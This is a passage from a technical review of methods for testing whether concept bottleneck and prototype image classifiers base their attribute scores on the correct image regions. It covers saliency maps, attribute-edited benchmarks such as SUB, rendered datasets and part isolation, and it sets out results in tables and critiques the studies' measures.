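| Standard CBM | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' model, without alignment losses | 43.2–47.2% | 30.2–34.7% |
| The same model with alignment losses | 62.8–70.5% | 42.4–47.2% |

If the images were 224 pixels wide, as is usual for these networks, the box covered 16% of the picture, so the standard CBMs built on transformers did no better than boxes placed at random. Some of these models' errors may come from the maps, since Huang and colleagues used a variant of Grad-CAM for the older models and direct similarity maps for their own.

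Their model replaces the average over the grid with many learned vectors, called prototypes, and matches each one at the single position where it fits best. Two extra losses encourage the deep feature grid to stay aligned with the image, so that, for example, flipping the image also flips the grid. A third loss pulls together the map centres of attributes that describe the same part and pushes the others apart.

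With a ResNet34 backbone, the location score was 21.1% for the standard CBM and 70.5% for the full new model. Species accuracy was 79.1% and 81.1%, so it would hardly have revealed the difference. But the third loss acts directly on the positions of the maps, so a better location score doesn't by itself show that the attributes depend on the right pixels. Huang and colleagues therefore also blacked out the relevant parts. Attribute accuracy fell more when the model was trained with the extra losses than without them, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

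### Better maps than responses

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this difference on four datasets in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*. Their label-free CBM cuts the image into patches and uses CLIP, which matches images with text, to estimate which attributes each patch shows. A training loss then pushes each attribute's heat map towards the patches that resemble that attribute's prototype.

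They measured how often the hottest area of the map contained the annotated part. They also blacked out the part's box and measured how much of the attribute's probability remained. The table compares their model with the detector-based VLG-CBM.

| Dataset | Part inside hottest area, VLG-CBM | Part inside hottest area, locality-aware | Probability kept, VLG-CBM | Probability kept, locality-aware |
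|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 53.8% | 72.4% | 90.4% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet animals | 54.8% | 82.4% | 98.7% | 88.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 20.9% | 71.6% | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin diseases) | 64.8% | 84.6% | 88.7% | 65.8% |

The new model improved on both measures, but its maps improved more than its responses. On ImageNet animals, the hottest area of the map contained the part in 82.4% of cases, yet blacking out the part left 88.4% of the probability. The loss acts on almost the same quantity that Grad-CAM displays, so the model was partly trained to produce good maps.

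The maps on CUB also became larger. Compared with an older label-free CBM, the hottest area covered 51.2% of the annotated box instead of 37.6%, but overlap rose only from 28.3% to 29.7%. In a single image with these average values, the hottest area would be about 75% larger, and the share of it inside the box would fall from 53% to 42%. A less precise map can therefore score higher on a measure that counts how much of the part is covered but ignores how much of the map falls outside it.

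The deletion results probably understate the response, because a probability near 1 changes little even when the raw score changes a lot. In an image with the model's average values on CUB, the probability would fall from about 0.85 to 0.68, equivalent to the raw score falling from about 1.8 to 0.7. Jeon and colleagues did not report deleting a control region elsewhere in the image, so the black box itself could have caused some of the fall.

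### CLIP maps that find parts the score cannot detect

Many recent CBMs use CLIP to score attributes. CLIP turns an image and a phrase into vectors, and the cosine between the vectors measures how well the image and phrase match. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this score depends on a part being visible. It compared images of a class with the part visible, images of the same class with the part hidden or out of frame, and images of another class that never has the part.

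| Dataset | Part visible | Part not visible, same class | Different class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the part had the higher average score, so guessing would give 50%. On CUB, changing the class lowered the score by almost 3 points, while hiding the part made no real difference. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that images with a missing part are more often close-ups, which may raise their scores. Comparing the same photograph before and after an edit would be a cleaner test.

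They also divided each score into contributions from every layer, attention head and image position. On ImageNet, the combined map overlapped the annotated parts by 46% and classified 71% of pixels correctly as inside or outside the part. Although the map could locate a part that was present, the score did not distinguish images with the part from images of the same class without it (AUC 0.495, no better than chance).

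Kazmierczak and colleagues then gave more weight to attention heads whose maps overlapped the annotated parts, and filtered out unusually large patch values, which tend to hold information about the whole image. These changes raised the AUC to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB, but the scores were still poor detectors.

### Prototypes that depend on pixels outside the box

Part-prototype networks explain a classification by showing which image patches resemble training examples. The best-known, ProtoPNet, compares each position in its feature grid with learned prototypes and keeps each prototype's highest similarity. To show where a prototype matched, it enlarges the similarity map and draws a box around the highest 10% of values. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this method assumes the network has preserved spatial information.

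Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption on CUB in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and searched for small changes outside its box that lowered that score. If the score depended only on what was inside the box, no such change would lower it. They measured the drop as a share of the original score, and the movement of the box as 1 minus the overlap between its old and new positions.

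| Model | Prototype score lost | Movement of the box | Species accuracy before and after | Score lost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 1.7% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8%, 76.0% | 8.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5%, 70.4% | 1.7% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6%, 75.8% | 0.1% |

All four models depended on pixels outside the box, at least under deliberately harmful changes. The models calculate similarity in different ways, so their percentages may not be comparable. ProtoTree's top prototype lost only 6.5% of its score, but the model's accuracy fell by 12 points, more than any other model's. Checking only the top prototype can therefore miss a large effect on the decision.

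The last column shows the results after Sacha and colleagues retrained the models on images with randomly disturbed rectangles. For three of the models, they also added a loss that penalised changes in the similarity map when everything outside the area of highest similarity was removed. Retraining reduced the dependence but did not guarantee locality. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses a different design that avoids much of the problem by running each segment through the network separately.

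Even a strictly local match doesn't show what the prototype responds to within the patch. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, points out that a similarity score doesn't indicate whether colour or shape produced the match.

### Finding shortcuts across a dataset

A shortcut that appears in only a few photographs is easy to miss when someone looks through maps one by one. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, collect the maps into segment attribution tables. A segmentation model first finds named regions, such as eyes, ears and watermarks. For each region *i*, the table records the mean heat per pixel:

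*āᵢ* = Σₚ *Mᵢ*(*p*) *A*(*p*) / Σₚ *Mᵢ*(*p*)

*Mᵢ* is the region's mask and *A* is the heat map. If the map has negative values, the method uses the absolute value of the mean. It then ranks the regions in each image and averages the ranks over the dataset.

To test the method, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and added watermarks to some of the zebra photographs. They then made tables from test images that all had watermarks. With 10% of the training zebras marked, the watermark had an average rank of 9.7 out of 12. At 15% it ranked 5.0, second only to the eyes, and at 25% it ranked 2.3, ahead of every other region. Yet at 25%, accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. When every training zebra had a watermark, the difference reached 50 points, because the network classified every unmarked zebra as a horse.

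The same table could summarise a single assigned feature. If the heatmap for a "black wing" score were regularly hotter over heads or branches than over wings, the tester would know which regions to swap first.

Ranking regions by mean heat can understate large ones. Suppose a watermark covers 1% of an image with a mean heat of 0.009, and the background covers 80% with a mean of 0.001. The watermark ranks higher, although the background has about nine times as much heat in total. Hinns and Martens also record each region's total heat and mask size, which makes such cases visible. A region that the segmentation model misses still can't appear in the tables.

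### Using maps to choose what to test

A map describes one unchanged image, while an intervention shows what happens when part of the image changes. A map over the wing may look the same whether the feature depends on the wing or on information leaked from the head, but swapping the head would distinguish the two cases. In the RIVAL10 experiments, classifiers with similar maps responded very differently to noise.

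Maps can show that a feature is active in regions nobody thought to test, such as a watermark, which a tester who hides only heads and wings would miss. They also take little work to make because they need no edited images, so a tester can map a whole dataset before deciding which interventions are worth the effort.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, followed up an earlier search of this kind, in which other researchers had inspected Grad-CAM maps and altered images to label individual units of a ResNet-50 as responding to the object or to something spurious. Augustin and colleagues used an image generator to make realistic pictures that raised or lowered a chosen unit's activity. For one unit that the earlier work had labelled spurious for "fiddler crab", the pictures suggested that it responds to sand. Generated pictures can differ in several ways at once, so replacing only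 the sand in an image would be a useful next step.

Many testers look at the photographs with the highest scores, but these may not reveal a shortcut the network has learned. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts on images where squares were usually on the left. The six images with the highest "square" scores all showed large squares, with no clear pattern in their position. Among six images with scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, where squares usually appeared in training. For a "black wing" feature, a tester should therefore also make maps for birds with middling scores, such as white-winged birds with black heads.

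## Changing one attribute of an object and keeping the rest

Swapping the background can show whether a feature depends on an object's surroundings, but not which part of the object it depends on. If a blue jay moves from a branch to a beach, its crown, wings and throat still have the colours that occur together in blue jays, so a crown score that depends on the wings will be the same as one that depends on the crown.

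Editing a single attribute can show whether a score depends on that attribute or on the rest of the object. Suppose the tester makes the blue jay's crown yellow and leaves the rest of the bird unchanged, so that the two no longer match. In the notation *f*(*a*, *b*, *r*), only *a* changes. A grounded "yellow crown" score rises and a grounded "blue crown" score falls, while a score that depends on the wings, or on recognising the species, does not change.

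### Two linked images

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 38,400 generated images of birds from 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced by a value that the species doesn't normally have. The 32 replacement values are 27 colours, four patterns and one bill shape. The benchmark covers 768 combinations of species and attribute, with 50 images of each. Since the birds resemble those in CUB, researchers can use the images to test models already trained on CUB.

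The images come from FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model. Such a generator starts from random noise. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image, guided by a text prompt, and the generator removes some of it. When Bader and colleagues asked FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary blue jay with a blue crown. They therefore developed Tied Diffusion Guidance, which generates two images together:

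1. Both images start from the same noise. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown and the other for any bird with a yellow crown, which is easier for the generator.
2. At each step, the network predicts the noise in each image separately, and the method compares the two predictions at every position.
3. Where the predictions are similar, both images use their average. Where they differ, each image keeps its own.
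4. The share of positions that count as similar, η, shrinks as the images take shape. In the last steps, the two images develop independently.
5. The method keeps the blue jay and discards the other bird.

If *t* runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), the share is

η(*t*) = 1 for *t* > *t*ₘₐₓ, ((*t* − *t*ₘᵢₙ)/(*t*ₘₐₓ − *t*ₘᵢₙ))ᵏ for *t* between *t*ₘᵢₙ and *t*ₘₐₓ, and 0 for *t* < *t*ₘᵢₙ

For colours and shapes, *t*ₘₐₓ is 0.9, *t*ₘᵢₙ is 0.2 and *k* is 10. Until *t* falls to 0.9, the method averages every position, so the two images are identical. At *t* = 0.85 it still averages about 48% of positions, but at *t* = 0.55 it averages only 0.1%. The yellow crown presumably forms while the method is still averaging, before the blue jay prompt acts alone. Patterns are harder to change, so for them *t*ₘₐₓ is 0.6, which keeps the images identical for longer. The second prompt for a pattern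 names a species that has it, such as a song sparrow for a striped breast.

### Choosing and checking the images

Bader and colleagues chose the 33 species by generating 20 ordinary images of every CUB species and keeping the species that a trained bird classifier recognised in all 20. They used the vision-language model InternVL-2.5-8B to choose the attributes, keeping the 45 that it could identify in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy. This gave 1,485 pairs of species and attribute.

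They generated 500 images for each pair. InternVL had to pick the new attribute from a list, and they kept the 50 images for which it was most confident of the right answer. If fewer than 50 passed, they dropped the pair, which left 831. Four volunteers then checked 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed attributes that were clearly right in fewer than 90% of those images. They also removed pairs in which too much else had changed or the species already had the attribute. (Yellow crowns, their example of the method, are not among the final 32.)

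Because of this selection, the new attribute is usually easy to see. For the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual list of 112, average correctness was 98.9% in the volunteers' ratings. When a class-level label in CUB marks one of these attributes as present, the annotation of the individual photograph matches it only 57.5% of the time.

The images preserve the rest of the bird less reliably. The volunteers recognised the intended species more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, and more than 90% of the time for only ten. Some images therefore change much more than one attribute. This matters little when testing whether a score detects a visible yellow throat, but it does matter when trying to attribute a wrong answer to a particular part of the bird.

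### Finding the new attribute and dropping the old one

Bader and colleagues report how often a model detects the new attribute and how often it correctly treats the old one as absent. The table shows how often the model still reports the old attribute, which is 100% minus the second figure. The last column gives accuracy on all 112 attributes in the CUB test set. All values are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

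| Model | New attribute reported | Old attribute still reported | Difference | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, attributes trained separately from species | 40.8 | 48.4 | −7.6 | 96.7 |
| CBM, trained jointly | 34.3 | 46.0 | −11.7 | 96.9 |
| CBM, trained separately, instance-level labels | 32.8 | 26.4 | +6.4 | 85.3 |
| CBM, trained jointly, instance-level labels | 27.1 | 32.9 | −5.8 | 86.0 |
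| CBM with a separate network per attribute | 0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | 79.4 |
| CEM | 45.7 | 12.8 | +32.9 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 3.2 | +90.8 | 82.5 |

The standard CBM predicted the old attribute more often than the new one. In one example, the image showed a blue jay with a changed crown, and the model predicted exactly the attributes of an ordinary blue jay. This is consistent with the model recognizing the species and predicting its usual attributes, which class-level labels encourage.

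The CBM with a separate network for each attribute shows why both scores are necessary. It correctly predicted that the old attribute was absent in 100% of cases, the best result of any model, because it almost never predicts that any attribute is present. This could also explain its 79.4% accuracy on CUB. CBMs trained on the annotators' confidence instead of yes-or-no labels showed a similar but weaker effect. They were correct on the old attribute in 92–94% of cases but detected the new one in only 6–13%.

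Bader and colleagues conclude that every CBM's detection rate is below chance, which they set at 50%, but that is a poor baseline for a model that has learned that most attributes are usually absent. The difference between the rate of detecting the new attribute and the rate of falsely reporting the old one is more useful, since it is zero for any model that reports both equally often, whether never, always or at random. By this measure, the CEM clearly responded to the edits even though it detected fewer than half of the new attributes. Instance-level labels also look better than the detection rates suggest, because they reduced false reports of the old attribute more than they reduced detection of the new one. This measure is only approximate, however, because some attributes are easier to detect than others and the two rates don't cover exactly the same images.

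### CLIP-type models

Bader and colleagues also tested six models from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which had to choose either one value from a group, such as all the crown colours, or "none". Guessing would pick the new value 9.3% of the time, so the results aren't comparable with the CBMs' yes-or-no scores.

The models chose the new value in 39.2% to 46.8% of cases, with EVA-CLIP scoring highest, while people chose it in 92.4%. The models chose the old value in 18.3% to 26.9% of cases, two to three times the rate expected from guessing. EML Munich, the research group that created SUB, calls this a specific type of hallucination. Every model still chose the new value more often than the old one, so large-scale training seems to weaken the influence of the species without removing it.

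A model could choose correctly without using the right part, for example by matching "yellow throat" to any bird with some yellow on it. The tester would also have to check that the same edit leaves the scores for yellow wings and a yellow belly unchanged.

### Generated images or new combinations

The fall from about 96% on CUB to 40.8% on SUB overstates the effect of the substitution. The first figure is accuracy over present and absent attributes, while the second is accuracy over present attributes only. SUB's images are also generated rather than photographed, in addition to showing birds with unusual combinations of attributes. The high human scores show that the attributes are visible, but people may cope with generated images better than a network trained on photographs does.

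A suitable control would be images of a blue jay with its normal blue crown, generated and filtered in the same way. If a CBM found the blue crown in those images as often as in photographs, the generated style could not explain its failure on yellow crowns. If it missed many of the blue crowns too, part of the failure would come from the images.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that edited images are harder for networks. SUB has no picture of each bird before the change, so the paper introduces synCUB, which has 2,933 pairs of a real CUB photograph and a copy in which an image editor changed one attribute. An ordinary attribute classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.58 on the original photographs and 0.42 on the edited ones. Most attributes in an edited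 image should be the same as before, so the new combination of attributes is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Some of the edits are also wrong, since people in a blind check rejected about 10% of the pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

Pairs let the tester measure each feature's change directly. Klotz and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a backbone's features as many units of which only a few are active at once. They matched units to CUB attributes using the labels, then checked whether the units switched on or off when the attribute was edited:

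score = (average change in units for the added attribute) − (average change in units for the removed attribute)

If the "yellow crown" units switch on, the first change is 1, and if the "blue crown" units switch off, the second is −1. A pair with both changes scores 2. An untrained autoencoder scored almost zero. In TopK autoencoders, adding units generally improved the match with the labels, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply.

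Units for unedited attributes also switched on or off in 21% of cases. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it is large enough that a tester should compare any response with it. The editor may have changed more than one attribute, or a unit may respond to several. A sham edit, in which the editor redraws the crown in its original colour, would show how much of the change comes from the editing itself.

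### Newer models on SUB

Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, tested three more models on SUB. The isolated model uses a separate crop for each of five body regions, the joint model uses the whole bird, and APN-lite, a simplified attribute-prototype network, compares image positions with a learned vector for each attribute. For each image, the researchers checked whether the model scored the attribute's new value above the one typical of the species. As a control, they repeated the comparison on real photographs of the same species, where the typical value should usually score higher.

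| Model | New value higher, SUB | New value higher, real photographs | Difference | SUB, head attributes | SUB, other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated regions | 55.9% | 13.9% | 42.0 points | 33.2% | 71.9% |
| Joint | 44.4% | 15.8% | 28.6 points | 32.9% | 52.5% |
| APN-lite | 60.1% | 31.6% | 28.5 points | 57.3% | 62.0% |

APN-lite has the highest score on SUB, but it also scores the unusual value higher in almost a third of real photographs. After subtracting that rate, it does no better than the joint model. The clearest case is eye colour, where APN-lite scored the new colour higher in 77.5% of SUB images but also in 65.8% of real photographs. Most of its apparent success on eye colour therefore does not depend on the edit.

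The isolated model almost never followed a change of eye colour (0.3%). It uses one head crop for 112 attributes, and that crop does not separate the eye from the crown or the bill. When Ngo and colleagues gave the bill, crown, eye, throat and nape their own crops, the model followed 42.0% of changes to head attributes, up from 33.2%, but still only 1.7% of changes to eye colour.

Instance-level labels also helped in this comparison, raising the isolated model's score from 55.9% to 62.8% and the joint model's from 44.4% to 52.3%. The control with real photographs can't show how the generated style affects these results, because only the SUB images are generated.

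### Birds with interchangeable parts

Rendered images avoid that problem because the training and test images can come from the same program. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50,500 images of 50 imaginary bird species. Each species has a unique combination of parts, chosen from four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four pairs of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings. The parts allow 2,592 combinations, which leaves many new birds to test. A tester can render the same scene again with a different tail or no tail, and knows exactly what changed.

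The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so missing parts are not new to the network. When the remaining parts fit several species, training treats all those species as equally correct. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test images.

Ngo and colleagues used FunnyBirds to test new combinations without a change in image style. They left ten species out of training, but each part of those species also appeared in other species. A joint CBM correctly identified 94–99% of parts on familiar species. On the new ones, it correctly identified 81% of wings, 77% of eyes, 72% of beaks and only 26% of tails. A model that used a separate crop for each part identified at least 98% of each kind of part on the new species, so the parts themselves were easy to recognise.

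Ngo and colleagues tested whether the joint CBM inferred one part from another by covering parts of birds whose parts were combined in new ways. For example, they measured how often the model wrongly reported the tail that usually accompanies a certain beak when that beak was visible and when it was covered. Covering the companion part lowered the rate of such errors by 5.5 percentage points, averaged over all pairs of parts. The rate hardly changed for the model with separate crops. Inferring one part from another therefore explains some of the joint CBM's errors, but this test doesn't show that it explains most of them.

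New combinations of attributes also lead to errors in real photographs. Ngo and colleagues divided traffic signs into attributes such as shape, colour and pictogram, and tested a joint CBM on combinations missing from its training data. It identified 98.2% of pictograms on familiar signs but only 30.4% on the new ones. Of the wrong pictograms it predicted with enough confidence to count, 84% had appeared with the same frame in training, compared with the 18% expected from pictogram frequency alone. However, the new signs also had many rare pictograms, and a model with separate crops for the frame and the centre did only slightly better, at 38.4%. The figures therefore reflect both new combinations and rare pictograms. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the failures on SUB occur only because its images are generated.

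FunnyBirds gives testers exact control, but its simple shapes and plain colours make it less realistic than photographs. Testers also have to train a model on it first, so they can't use it to check a model that someone already uses on photographs. Hesse and colleagues also tried textured parts and real backgrounds, but the networks learned to ignore these and the results hardly changed. Hesse and colleagues recommend using natural images as well.

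Rendered scenes can reveal faults that are hard to measure in photographs. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet matched to its prototypes. Only 51% touched the same part of the bird as the prototype, 26.3% touched no part at all, and 18.5% contained four or five parts.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach with a generator of cartoon robots. Each robot has nine body parts with two basic forms, and the feet come in ten finer types. A tester can set how often each robot appears, or leave one type of foot out of training. The generator can also vary image resolution and label quality, so a tester could measure separately how a new combination, a blurred part and a wrong label affect the same feature. Such tools are still uncommon in this field. Of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed,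 72 used CUB.

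## What strict isolation improves, what it costs and what it cannot rule out

If a wing feature receives only the wing's pixels and the mask is fixed, swapping the bird's head cannot change the feature. But the feature may still be less accurate than it was without isolation, and it may respond to the outline of the mask or to the wrong property of the wing.

### A two-stage model with isolated parts

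The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 two-stage model, which learns part masks from the whole image and then computes each part's features from that part's patches alone. Aniraj and colleagues compared the two-stage model with a single-stage model that uses late masking. They also trained the two-stage model's second stage with three kinds of mask.

| Model | Part agreement, CUB | Part agreement, CelebA | Part specificity, CUB | Part specificity, CelebA | Overlap with disease, CheXpert |
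|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage | 50.3 | 49.5 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.58 |
| Two stages, straight-through masks | 73.9 | 97.5 | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.76 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 71.0 | 80.3 | 0.052 | 0.163 | 0.56 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 42.0 | 69.4 | 0.046 | 0.167 | 0.28 |

Part agreement measures how well the learned parts match annotated ones, from 0 (chance) to 100. Part specificity and most predictive part overlap (MPPO, the last column) are the measures from the probing benchmark.

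With straight-through masks, specificity rose by 60% on CUB and about tenfold on CelebA. Isolation may not account for the whole increase, because the single-stage model's backbone stayed frozen while the second stage's was trained, and each model learned its own parts. The benchmark's comparison of frozen backbones is better controlled, because early and late masking used the same part masks.

### Does the soft-mask result prove leakage?

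Soft masks let each part take in a little information from the others. Aniraj and colleagues write that the overlap of 0.28 proves that even this small exchange makes the model exploit leakage. The other results don't fit that explanation well. The single-stage model doesn't limit the exchange of information, yet its overlap is twice as high. Hard masks allow no exchange, yet their overlap is slightly lower than the single-stage model's. If leakage alone determined the overlap, hard masks should do as well as straight-through masks, since both isolate the parts completely.

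Poorer part discovery is a better explanation. Like the hard and soft masks, the single-stage model's masks often shrank to the left lung, so disease in the right lung could lie outside every part. Straight-through masks were the largest, and larger parts tend to score higher on MPPO, so size alone may explain some of the rise to 0.76.

Leakage could still be an indirect cause. Aniraj and colleagues argue that training does little to enlarge a small mask if information from the rest of the image reaches the model anyway. That may be why the soft masks stayed small, but it doesn't explain why the single-stage model, which leaks more, did better.

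Aniraj and colleagues found that soft masks slightly lowered the accuracy of their 2025 model. It fell from 86.1% to 85.7% on CUB birds with new backgrounds, and from 88.6% to 86.3% on the hardest group in MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. The model merges its parts into one foreground mask, so these results concern leakage from the background, not between parts.

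Giving all four 2026 models the same fixed part masks would separate the two explanations. Moving each mask to a random place in the chest would show how often a part of that size overlaps the disease by chance. In the benchmark, where the masks were the same, early masking raised RAD-DINO's overlap by half as much as the full two-stage model did. This suggests that better masks contributed much of the rest.

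### What isolation costs

The two-stage model needs 37.8 billion operations per image, compared with 17.2 billion for the single stage. On the same graphics card, it processes 143 images per second instead of 310.

The loss in accuracy from strict isolation depends on the dataset. The table gives mean average precision for CUB and CelebA and the area under the ROC curve for CheXpert, all on a scale of 0 to 100.

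| Source of the attribute scores | CUB | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage model | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Isolated second stage | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Sum of the first and second stages | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Aniraj and colleagues attribute the isolated stage's lower scores to the loss of shortcuts. The summed score is not local, because the first stage uses the whole image. On CheXpert, a user can therefore have a local score, with an AUC of 81.0, or a score that includes outside information, with an AUC of 88.4. This trade-off remains even though Aniraj and colleagues present the sum as evidence that a designer doesn't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

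Isolating the whole object from its background sacrifices less accuracy. A fully trained DINOv2 classified 91.6% of ordinary CUB photographs correctly, but only 68.4% of birds on new backgrounds. The 2025 two-stage model with eight parts, which learned its masks from class labels alone, scored 90.4% on the ordinary photographs and 86.2% on the new backgrounds, about one point lower and almost 18 points higher than DINOv2.

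### Classifying one object at a time

OCCAM, the method of Rubinstein and colleagues, isolates objects by grey filling and cropping, without additional training. CLIP encodes each crop separately, a selection rule identifies the crop that shows the main object, and CLIP classifies only that crop.

The selection rule greatly affects the results. One rule picks the crop for which CLIP gives the true label the highest probability, but nobody would know the true label in practice. The other picks a crop without using the label, based on how uncertain five CLIP models are about each crop. The headline results for all three datasets below use the true label.

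| Dataset and measure | CLIP without masks | OCCAM, object chosen with the true label | OCCAM, object chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, hardest group | 83.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| UrbanCars, hardest group | 87.2% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds, all images | 91.9% | 95.2% | 88.6% |

UrbanCars contains images of city and country cars with backgrounds and nearby objects that may not match the car. Without the true label, OCCAM still helped on UrbanCars and helped slightly on Waterbirds, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9.

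Using the true label to choose a crop can inflate accuracy even when the crops contain no useful information. In a two-class task, if five crops each produced a random answer, at least one would be right in 97% of images, and the rule would select that crop. The perfect score on UrbanCars is therefore weak evidence by itself.

Rubinstein and colleagues checked for this problem on Waterbirds. In a sample of 100 images, the rule picked something other than the bird only five times. Accuracy with the true outlines of the birds was 96.7%, close to the 96.0% in the table. So on this dataset, the result with the true label is a reasonable estimate of what isolation could achieve if a model could reliably find the bird. They report no such check for the other two datasets.

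Isolation can also show how much of a failure comes from the background. CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals in common surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and in less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 points lower on the photographs with less common surroundings. Removing the backgrounds reduced the gap to 8.5 points with the true label and 8.8 without it. More than half of the gap remained, probably because the animals in the less common surroundings are harder to recognise for other reasons.

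### Breaking the correlation during training

A designer can also train a network to ignore the background, instead of removing the background when the network is in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* does this with AutoBackSwap. A small network learns to separate objects from backgrounds, using coarse masks for a few hundred images. Another network fills the hole left by each object. During training, the method rotates, resizes and moves the objects and pastes them onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

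For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 images in a little over four hours. The hardest version of the task has no training photographs of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 33.4% accuracy on its worst group, and AutoBackSwap raised this to 92.2%. An earlier method that used exact masks for every training image reached 79.1%. Qwen3-VL, a recent vision-language model, scored 70.6% without training on the task, even though its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background.

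Mask quality affected accuracy more than the quality of the filled backgrounds. Filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points. Accuracy fell sharply when the coarse training labels left out the edges of the birds, but only slightly when labels included too much background.

After training, the classifier needs no segmentation and takes no longer to run than before. But it still receives the whole image, so its features aren't guaranteed to be local. The paper states that the method doesn't address spurious features within the foreground. Each bird's head stays attached to its own wings, so a "black wing" score could still depend on the head. To weaken that link, a designer would have to recombine body parts in the training images.

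### What the mask reveals

Even with early masking, the mask can reveal the label. Sourget and colleagues found this with glaucoma, and Rong and colleagues found it in evaluations that delete pixels.

A mask can hold more than enough information to encode the class. On a 14 by 14 grid, it has 196 yes-or-no values, and eight are enough to identify one of 200 species. Ordinary wing masks won't contain a code for the species, but training a network to produce masks using a classification loss favors masks that help identify it. Removing the losses that keep parts coherent and using one part instead of four lowered the 2025 model's accuracy on new backgrounds from 86.1% to 80.2%. The masks may have encoded the class, or they may have included more of the background.

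If a segmentation network computes the mask from the whole image, content outside the segment can also affect the feature by shifting the mask. To measure this effect, a tester can change the background and compute the feature twice, once with the old mask and once with a new one. If the pixels inside the old mask are unchanged, the first result must match the original value, so any change in the second comes from the new mask.

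The network that makes the masks can also select the wrong object. When the 2025 model used eight parts on MetaShift, one of them regularly covered indoor objects, which are more common in photographs of cats. Removing that part raised accuracy on the hardest group from 78.8% to 81.7%. Isolation did not prevent the error but made it easier to find and correct, because the user could see exactly which patches the classifier received.

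### Keeping the mask and replacing its pixels

A tester can find out whether a score depends on the mask by keeping the mask and changing what is inside it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses a similar idea to evaluate heat maps. It starts with pairs of images that are identical except for a planted trigger in one of them. It then replaces the pixels under a mask with pixels from the clean image instead of blanking them out. The paper argues that this makes the information revealed by the mask negligible.

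For a "black wing" score, the control could work as follows:

1. Choose one bird with black wings and one with white wings, and save both wing masks.
2. Cut a rectangle of feathers from well inside each wing, so that it doesn't include the wing's edge.
3. Fill each mask with each kind of feather, repeating the rectangle where necessary, and make everything else grey.
4. Compute the score for all four images with the saved masks.

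Suppose the black-winged bird's mask gets raw scores of 3.0 with black feathers and −1.0 with white ones, and the other mask gets 2.0 and −2.0. Changing the feathers then moves the score by 4.0, and changing the mask moves it by 1.0. The score depends mostly on the pixels, but the outline, size or position of the wing also has an effect.

Repeating the rectangle may disturb the network, so the tester should also fill the first mask with black feathers from a third bird. If the outline affects the score, that would be a fault when the attribute is colour but not when it is wing shape.

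A simpler check is to fill every mask with the same grey and train a new classifier on the resulting images. If the classifier predicts wing colour better than chance, the masks contain information about colour. The original feature may not use that information, so the test with replaced feathers is still necessary.

### The wrong content inside the right segment

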